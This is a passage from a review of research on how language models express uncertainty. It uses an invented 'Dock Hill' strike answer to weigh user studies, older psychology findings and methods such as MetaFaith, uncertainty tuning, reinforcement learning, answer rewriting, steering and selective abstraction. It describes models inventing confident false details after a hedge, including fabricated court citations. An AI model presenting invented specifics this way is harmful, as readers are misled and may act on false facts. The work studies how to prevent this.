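|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, hedges matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. Readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.26 for readers and 0.10 for the model, mostly because readers were overconfident.

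The second experiment had 179 participants and nine kinds of explanation, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", or similar wording) with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version was a single sentence of about nine words with no explanation.

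Hedges clearly lowered readers' confidence. Longer explanations raised it, and the biggest measured increase was between no explanation and a short one. But the added length didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

The last row of the table comes from a simulation with the same data, in which Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the hedge matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low-confidence answer. Readers can evidently use a hedge when it is informative. The figures are slightly too good because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to improve the result. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65 rather than 0.69, which is still better than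 with ordinary explanations.

Even informative hedges did not help participants answer the exam questions more accurately. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Readers can therefore learn from a caveat that an answer is doubtful, but they may need to look elsewhere for a better one.

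#### When a hedge and detail appear together

In the Dock Hill answer, the opening caveat should make a reader less confident that there was a strike, but the date, the 400 men and the settlement should make the reader more confident, because they make the answer longer and more like a real account. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, and that could easily vary with the length of the answer or the distance between the caveat and the detail the reader wants.

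The second experiment varied both hedging and length, but it doesn't settle this. The reported effect of length is an average over all three levels of confidence, so it could be smaller when an answer opens with "I am not sure". The hedged explanations also differed from the Dock Hill answer, which gives its details without mentioning the doubt again. The researchers had told the models to explain why they were not sure, so much of the extra text gave reasons for doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was unsure whether two colliding carts would have the same velocity, and then suggested that they might be moving in different directions.

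*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also varied both, with two levels of detail and three of confidence. The detailed answers differed in their citations, facts and statistics, which is closer to the Dock Hill answer than a difference in length alone. But the researchers based the answers on verified facts to keep differences in accuracy from affecting the results. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of style, but it can't show whether a caveat protects readers from false details.

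It is reasonable for readers to find detail convincing when it comes from a person. If a neighbour says that a strike lasted eleven weeks, she has probably read or heard this somewhere, so the number is some evidence that the strike happened. The same inference fails for a language model, which can produce "eleven weeks" without any source.

### Older research on detail and disclaimers

Psychologists studied how people respond to detail and to disclaimers long before chatbots existed. Their experiments suggest how readers might respond to a chatbot answer that hedges and then goes into detail, but they tested people in other situations.

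Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that added detail can make a story seem more likely when it should seem less so. They described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist.

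That objection works less well for another of their experiments, which used two groups of professional forecasters. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. The other judged how likely this was to happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher probability. The invasion gave people a reason for the break. The pay cut at Dock Hill could have a similar effect by making the strike easier to imagine.

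*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people explained or imagined how something might be true, and often became more confident that it was. Koehler's explanation is that people temporarily treat the hypothesis as fact while they work on it, and continue to see it that way when they later judge how likely it is. A charitable reader of the Dock Hill answer does something similar by reading each detail as if it began "if the strike took place". The comparison is loose, because the participants mostly produced the explanations themselves, whereas a chatbot's user only has to read one.

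People may also remember a claim but forget the warning that came with it. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) told younger and older adults either once or three times that certain health claims were false. The repeated warnings helped at first. Three days later, however, older adults were more likely to remember a claim as true if they had been warned about it three times rather than once. The repetition had presumably made the claim familiar, while the memory that it was false had faded.

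Readers might forget "I cannot confirm" even more easily than "this is false", because it is weaker. But chatbot users can often reread an answer, and most answers don't repeat a claim several times. None of the chatbot experiments described here tested what people remembered days later.

### Hedges in text that people pass on

A caveat can also disappear when someone copies, edits or summarises an answer. This is especially likely with the Dock Hill answer because its caveat is in a separate sentence, so someone who copies "It began in March 1911" into a timeline leaves the caveat out. If the hedge were in the same sentence, as in "It may have begun in March 1911", they would have to remove it deliberately.

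However, doctors who edit AI drafts don't seem to strip out hedges. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied software that drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained a hedge where there had been none, and 3,135 lost every hedge they had. The most common substitution changed "likely" to "possibly".

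The number of hedges in the passages rose from 6,990 to 10,381 after the clinicians' edits, but the passages also became longer, from an average of 3.8 to 5.45 words per section. The rate of hedging therefore hardly changed, from 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. The word list used to count hedges was also very broad and included "if" and "or". The main comparison left out the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted entirely, some of which may have contained caveats.

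The result is still evidence against the idea that editors usually remove doubt. But clinicians are unusual editors because they took part in the conversation, understand the subject and are responsible for the note. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar strike has none of these advantages.

Automatic summaries are more likely to change hedges. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used an open Japanese language model to classify 74 long health videos as real or fake. The model mistook 1 of the 64 fake videos for real when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries by another model. The summaries had fewer conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I wonder", and more formal ones, such as "it is considered that", but fewer hedges overall.

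The evidence doesn't support blaming the errors on the missing hedges. Words that express certainty also became rarer in the summaries, and Wake and colleagues conclude that a simple increase in certainty does not explain the errors. They suggest that the summaries made fake videos seem more coherent and authoritative. The summaries also made the classifier more likely to call any video real, since it correctly accepted 8 of the 10 real videos instead of 4. The main limitation is that the reader in this experiment was a language model, so the results may not apply to people.

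Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had gpt-oss-120b rate how strongly researchers stated their main result in different parts of their articles. In six of the eight journals, they stated it least strongly in the discussion section. A model that can read only the abstract may therefore miss some of the researchers' caution and present the finding with too much certainty.

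Thelwall did not test this last step, because he collected ratings of articles and not summaries. He also used only one model and did not compare its ratings with human judgements. The news experiment by Hagar and colleagues is more direct evidence, but most of the problems it found were missing attributions rather than missing hedges.

### Evidence of harm

The medical experiment is good evidence that people can follow a wrong answer that opens with a hedge, though less often than one without a hedge. It measured harm only as wrong answers to questions that a researcher had chosen. People might be more careful about their own symptoms, or more eager to accept a reassuring answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues mention a real 2023 case in which a lawyer submitted a court document citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. They don't report whether ChatGPT had expressed any doubt about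 those opinions, so the case shows only that people sometimes act on false details.

Readers may believe the details that follow a hedge more than the hedge warrants. This is still an inference, though the effects of length and the older research on detail make it plausible. The user studies described here asked people about whole answers. None asked how confident they were in a detail, such as a date or a settlement, that depended on a claim the model had already called doubtful.

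A direct test would use four versions of the same false answer, with and without an opening caveat and with and without details. Participants would rate how likely it was that the strike took place and, if they had seen the details, that it began in 1911. If people who read the caveat were more confident that the strike took place when details followed, the details would be offsetting some of the caveat's effect. Asking the same people again a few days later would show whether they still remembered the date after forgetting the caveat.

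## Ways to bring wording and content into line

The Dock Hill answer sounds surer about the date than about the strike. A developer could correct this by making the date sound more doubtful, by removing the date or making it less specific, or by having the model look up the strike before answering. Researchers have tried all of these, but most of the methods they have tested change only the wording.

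### Prompts about self-knowledge

MetaFaith, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed along with their benchmark, changes only a model's instructions, so it needs no training and no access to the model's parameters. A developer uses a "master" prompt to have a strong language model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the paper's tests) write instructions, then gives these to another model as its system prompt, the text that comes before every conversation. The most successful instructions describe an assistant that is very good at judging its own confidence and include examples of hedges.

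Across ten data sets, these instructions raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no request for uncertainty, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request. Liu and colleagues report a largest relative improvement of 61%. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers over those produced with the simple request 83% of the time, though the paper's abstract describes the latter as the "original generations".

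Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-knowledge and kept the examples of hedges to find out what the description contributed. The table shows the average cMFG on PopQA. Where there are two values, there is one for each of the two models that wrote the instructions.

| | Simple request | Hedge examples only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
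| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The description helped all four models, but the examples alone produced half to three quarters of the improvement, so a developer could get much of the benefit from a list of suitable phrases.

#### The danger of hedging everything

None of the scores in the table is above 0.75, which a model could get by making every answer sound like an even chance, if its confidence covered the whole range. Such a model's hedges wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to check. We can't tell from the scores whether MetaFaith's instructions moved hedges to the doubtful answers or just added more hedges everywhere. The human preferences don't settle this either, since people can prefer a cautious tone even if it doesn't help them spot errors.

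Any method that rewards hedging risks making a model hedge facts it knows. One of the prompts in UNCLE made Llama 3 8B hedge nearly all the facts it didn't know, but also most of those it did. A method should therefore make unhedged answers more reliable as well as adding hedges to doubtful ones.

### Training on hedged answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) builds hedging into the model. In the work by Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, the only inputs are the model and a set of questions, with no answer key. They prepare the training data as follows:

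1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Estimate the confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradict it.
3. Look up a hedge for that confidence, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55 or "very likely" for 0.8 to 0.9.
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer, or simply add a sentence such as "It is very likely."

They then train the original model to imitate the hedged answers. For 5,654 questions from PopQA, preparing the data took 15 hours and training a model took about two and a half.

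The version with hedges inside the sentence worked best. It raised the cMFG of OLMo 2 13B on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. These scores are slightly higher than a model could get by always using the same hedge if its confidence covered the whole range, and the trained model did vary its hedges.

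However, some of the resulting answers are strange. The trained model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers on PopQA. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, and in another sample it called Roger Michell "almost impossible". Low confidence in a guess is a good reason to doubt it, but naming an unlikely director doesn't usually help someone who wants to know who directed a film.

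This wording could mislead in another way if applied to Dock Hill. "It is unlikely that the strike began in March 1911" accurately conveys low confidence in the date, but it also suggests that the strike began at some other time, and therefore that it happened.

Measured accuracy fell slightly, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points for the best version of OLMo 2 13B. But Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name anywhere. "It is almost impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would therefore count as correct when Woody Allen was the director. This is a reasonable way to check that training hasn't changed the model's guesses, but it doesn't measure how often readers end up with the right answer.

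FUT also leaves consistent errors alone. If all ten samples give the same false date, step 3 assigns it the word "certain".

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model is first trained to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The main reward then depends on how closely these scores match the model's intrinsic confidence. Smaller rewards for correctness, calibration and format are meant to stop the model from improving its confidence scores at the expense of its answers.

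What they add is a bonus for accurate self-assessment. After each answer, the model predicts the share of its sentences whose confidence scores are about right. They compare this with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's confidence scores match better than the average for its group, the method multiplies that part of the training signal by 1 + Z. Suppose the scores are about right for 80% of the sentences in an answer. If the model predicts 90%, Z is 0.99 and the multiplier is 1.99. If it predicts 20%, Z is 0.64 and the multiplier is 1.64. Training therefore reinforces the answer about a fifth more strongly with the more accurate prediction.

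The trained model puts a number after each sentence. A second model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) then replaces the numbers with suitable hedges to produce ordinary prose. A developer can change the style of the hedges at this stage without repeating the training.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten data sets. The table shows the averages for two models. Faithfulness is measured by cMFG*, the variant that adjusts for the range of confidence a model uses.

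| | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-assessment bonus | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

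The new method was clearly the most faithful of these, and it did not reduce accuracy. The older methods appear to reduce accuracy more in this comparison than in their own papers. FUT lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points, though this was a rival team's version, tested on many tasks unlike the questions it was trained on.

The bonus's headline improvement of "up to 63%" is for Qwen, which ordinary reinforcement learning had made slightly less faithful. For Llama, the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning was 9%. The improvement over the original Llama is uncertain because its ten baseline scores are identical to those in the MetaFaith benchmark, which used the older cMFG and picked the best prompt for each data set. If those scores were reused, 0.60 and 0.84 are not on quite the same scale.

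On PopQA, the trained model's stated confidence followed its intrinsic confidence at low levels as well as high ones. This is some evidence that its high cMFG* doesn't come from always being fairly sure and never hedging, which can also produce a high score. The original models and FUT did worse at low levels, where a reader most needs a warning.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave MetaFaith instructions to three larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore express its confidence more faithfully than a much more accurate one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78% of the questions right, compared with 57% for the trained Qwen.

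Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to FUT's in 95% to 98% of comparisons on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. FUT tended to repeat the same phrases and sentence structures, especially in longer answers. The judges assessed how the hedges read, so their preferences don't show whether the hedges helped anyone find an error.

### Rewriting finished answers

Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC) leaves the model alone and edits its answers. "Retrieval" here means looking up hedges in a prepared list, not looking up facts. Yeh and colleagues start with an estimate of confidence in the finished answer. This can come from its wording, from token probabilities or from agreement among 20 sampled answers. They then correct the estimate with a formula fitted to an answer key:

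corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(original confidence) + b)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1, and w and b are fitted to the data. With w = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, a confidence of 0.9 would become 0.52, and 0.6 would become 0.31. Finally, the system finds five hedges that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and gpt-oss-20b uses them to rewrite the answer.

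Yeh and colleagues fitted the formula on 30% of each data set and tested it on the rest, using five open models from gpt-oss-20b to Gemma 4 31B. Agreement among samples was the best source of confidence. Using it reduced calibration error by 59% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and by 50% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Faithfulness Divergence, their measure of how surprised readers would be by the truth, fell by 66% on SQuAD 2.0 and 22% on MMLU. Both measures also improved when the researchers fitted the formula on one data set and used it on another. Three small language models stood in for readers, so the size of the benefit to people is unknown.

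These measures can improve even if the hedges become less informative. Suppose the original confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The best-fitting w is then about 0, and every answer gets the same corrected confidence, equal to the average accuracy. Calibration error would fall to nearly zero, even though the system would add much the same hedge to every answer.

As long as w is positive, the formula also preserves the order of the answers by confidence, so it can make an overconfident system sound less sure but can't improve how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. RALC's hedges can still be more informative than the original wording if the confidence comes from a better source, such as repeated sampling, which requires generating 20 answers for every question.

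RALC gives each answer a single confidence level, which suits an answer with one claim. For the Dock Hill answer, one level would have to cover the strike, the date, the cause and the settlement.

### Steering the model's tone

Ji and colleagues strengthen or weaken the direction for doubtful wording in a model's hidden states, so that the model's tone better matches its semantic entropy. This requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model, only the developer could do it.

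The table shows the average results for two models on three sets of short factual questions. Ji and colleagues counted every error made before steering as a confident one.

| Share of answers | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 32.4% | 0% | 48.5% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 22.3% | 3.4% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 46.9% | 0% | 45.3% | 7.8% |
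| Mistral 7B, after | 29.1% | 6.3% | 43.4% | 21.2% |

Steering cut confident errors by about a third, but roughly two thirds of that reduction came from refusals. It therefore worked mainly by stopping the models from giving wrong answers, and less by adding hedges to them. The models lost fairly few correct answers in the process. Llama gave about three fewer wrong answers for every correct answer it lost, and Mistral about six fewer.

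Refusing would solve the Dock Hill problem, since a refusal has no details. It is less clear what steering would do to a model that had already written a caveat. It might make every later sentence sound doubtful, or it might only strengthen the caveat.

### Making doubtful details vaguer

The methods so far leave a doubtful detail in place, unless the model refuses altogether. Selective Abstraction replaces it with something less specific. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) illustrate the idea with Google Bard's false claim that the James Webb telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative.

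The model first writes a normal answer and splits it into atomic claims. It rates its confidence in each, and for any claim below a chosen threshold it writes a series of vaguer versions. Here is an example with invented confidence scores:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897 | 0.60 |
| She was born in July 1897 | 0.70 |
| She was born in 1897 | 0.90 |
| She was born in the nineteenth century | 0.99 |

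With a threshold of 0.85, the system keeps the third version, the most specific one above the threshold. If no version is above the threshold, it drops the claim. The model then combines the selected claims into a new answer. This requires no training but adds several steps to each answer. Goren and colleagues report that it reduced errors more than extra reasoning did and took about as long.

To measure what a reader loses, they estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

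information = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata, a large public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. This gives "born in London" an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" a score of 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim would keep none.

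Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 open-ended questions about other subjects. An automated fact-checker compared each claim with Wikipedia. They varied the threshold and plotted the error rate against the information kept. Abstraction reduced the area under this curve by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for the other questions, compared with deleting doubtful claims. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on the biographies.

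It also did better than telling a model to be less specific when unsure. At the same level of information, that instruction led to error rates 12 points higher for the biographies and 10 points higher for the other questions. Working through the claims one at a time seems to matter, since a version that revised individual claims freely, without a series of alternatives, came much closer to the full method.

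An answer can be too vague to be useful. "She was born in the nineteenth century" is very likely to be true but may not help someone writing an obituary. Still, human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, by margins that varied across models.

The method also depends on the confidence ratings, so a false date stays if the model gives it a high confidence rating. A developer can adjust the threshold on a sample of fact-checked answers until the error rate is acceptable, but that rate may not hold for a different kind of question.

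#### When the subject may not exist

Dock Hill is a harder case than Amelia Earhart. A model could replace "the strike began in March 1911" with "the strike began in 1911" or "the strike took place in the early twentieth century", but none of these claims can be more probable than the strike itself. If there is a 30% chance that the strike happened and the threshold is 50%, the system should drop them all.

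It will do so only if the model's rating of the date reflects its uncertainty about whether the strike happened. The original answer is in the model's context when it assigns the ratings, so it might treat the strike as real and rate "the early twentieth century" as likely to be correct. The new answer would then sound more careful but still present the strike as real. The test can't show how often this would happen, because its biographies were all of notable people.

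### The Dock Hill answer, rewritten

The constructed answer can be repaired by hand in two ways. This version keeps all the details and hedges them:

> I cannot confirm that the Dock Hill miners' strike took place. If it did, it may have begun in March 1911, perhaps with about 400 men walking out. The cause may have been a cut in the rate paid for coal from wet seams. The owners might have reversed half of the cut eleven weeks later, and the men might then have gone back to work.

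This version removes the details that nothing supports:

> I cannot confirm that the Dock Hill miners' strike took place, and I have no reliable information about its date, cause or outcome. If you saw the name somewhere, that source would be a good place to start. Local newspapers or a county archive might also have a record.

The first version no longer states the date as a fact, and someone who copies a single sentence will probably copy its hedge too. But every sentence has much the same hedge, so a reader can't tell whether the date is more doubtful than the cause. The answer is also long and specific, which may make the strike seem more likely than the caveat suggests.

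The hedges are also too weak. With the probabilities assumed earlier, the year has only a 6% chance of being right, and the month has less. Respondents to Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey gave even "unlikely" a median probability of 20%. A phrase strong enough for 6%, such as "almost certainly not in 1911", would be odd to volunteer about a strike that may not have happened.

The reader learns from the second version that the model doesn't know and where to look instead. It contains no date that could be false and end up in someone's notes, and the reader loses nothing of value if the strike never happened.

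If the strike was real but obscure, the first version might contain a useful lead. A historian could search the newspapers of March 1911 in an hour, while a search with no date might take weeks. Such leads are sometimes worth having, since the models that Şenol and colleagues tested gave correct, unqualified answers to nearly a quarter of their questions about obscure facts. A model could therefore keep a detail if its repeated answers agreed on it, and say plainly that it was a guess to check. If the date changed between runs, the model would have little reason to mention it.

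### Looking it up

Unlike the other methods, a search can give the model new information about the strike. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. If no result mentions a Dock Hill strike, the model has a basis for reporting that it found no record, which is easier for a reader to understand than "I cannot confirm". This fits Jung and Gonen's informal observation that search often helps commercial assistants abstain.

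An empty search means more for some subjects than for others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the strike happened, and that a search never finds a record of an event that didn't happen. The chance that it happened, after a search finds nothing, is:

0.3 × m / (0.3 × m + 0.7)

Here m is the chance that the search would miss a real strike. If such strikes are well documented online and m is 5%, the result is about 2%. If most records are in archives and m is 80%, the result is about 26%, so the search has barely changed the estimate. The answer "there was no such strike" would be overconfident in the second case.

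Jung and Gonen describe three situations in which search is likely to fail:

- A rare term may return a few results, but the model knows so little about the subject that it still invents details.
- In languages other than English, a search may find too little about things that do exist, so the model declines to answer questions it should be able to answer.
- Some organisations can't let a model search the web, for reasons of privacy, security or cost. These include users in health care and national security, where errors can be especially harmful.

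A search for Dock Hill might also return partial matches, such as a place called Dock Hill and a miners' strike somewhere else, and the model might combine them into one event with real-looking sources. The tools that Hagar and colleagues tested had the relevant documents and still produced claims that went beyond them, so giving a model search results doesn't guarantee that it will stay within them.

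### What the tests covered

Each method was developed for particular kinds of question. The table shows how similar those questions are to the Dock Hill case, which involves a long answer about something that may not exist.

| Method | What it adjusts | Long answers | Things that may not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith | The model's instructions | Limited to 250 tokens | Some unanswerable questions, but no separate test of invented names |
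| FUT | Each assertion | No, short factual questions only | No |
| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | Each sentence | Some, such as worked solutions in mathematics | Some unanswerable questions |
| RALC | The whole answer | No | Some reading questions that the text doesn't answer |
| Steering | The model's hidden states | No, short factual questions only | No |
| Selective Abstraction | Each atomic claim | Yes, biographies and open-ended questions | No, real subjects only |
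| Web search | The model's input | Not measured | Informal observation only |

Unanswerable questions can only partly replace invented names when the score compares a model's wording with its intrinsic confidence, because a model that consistently gives the same false answer can still score well.

The procedures also don't address the Dock Hill problem directly. They estimate confidence in an answer, a sentence or a claim, but none explicitly limits confidence in a detail to the confidence in the event it belongs to. Under such a rule, if the strike has a confidence of 0.3, then the date, the 400 men and the settlement can each have at most 0.3, however consistently the model repeats them. The rule would be simple to state, but it would be difficult to work out which claims depend on which, especially in a long answer where the caveat and the detail are several paragraphs apart.
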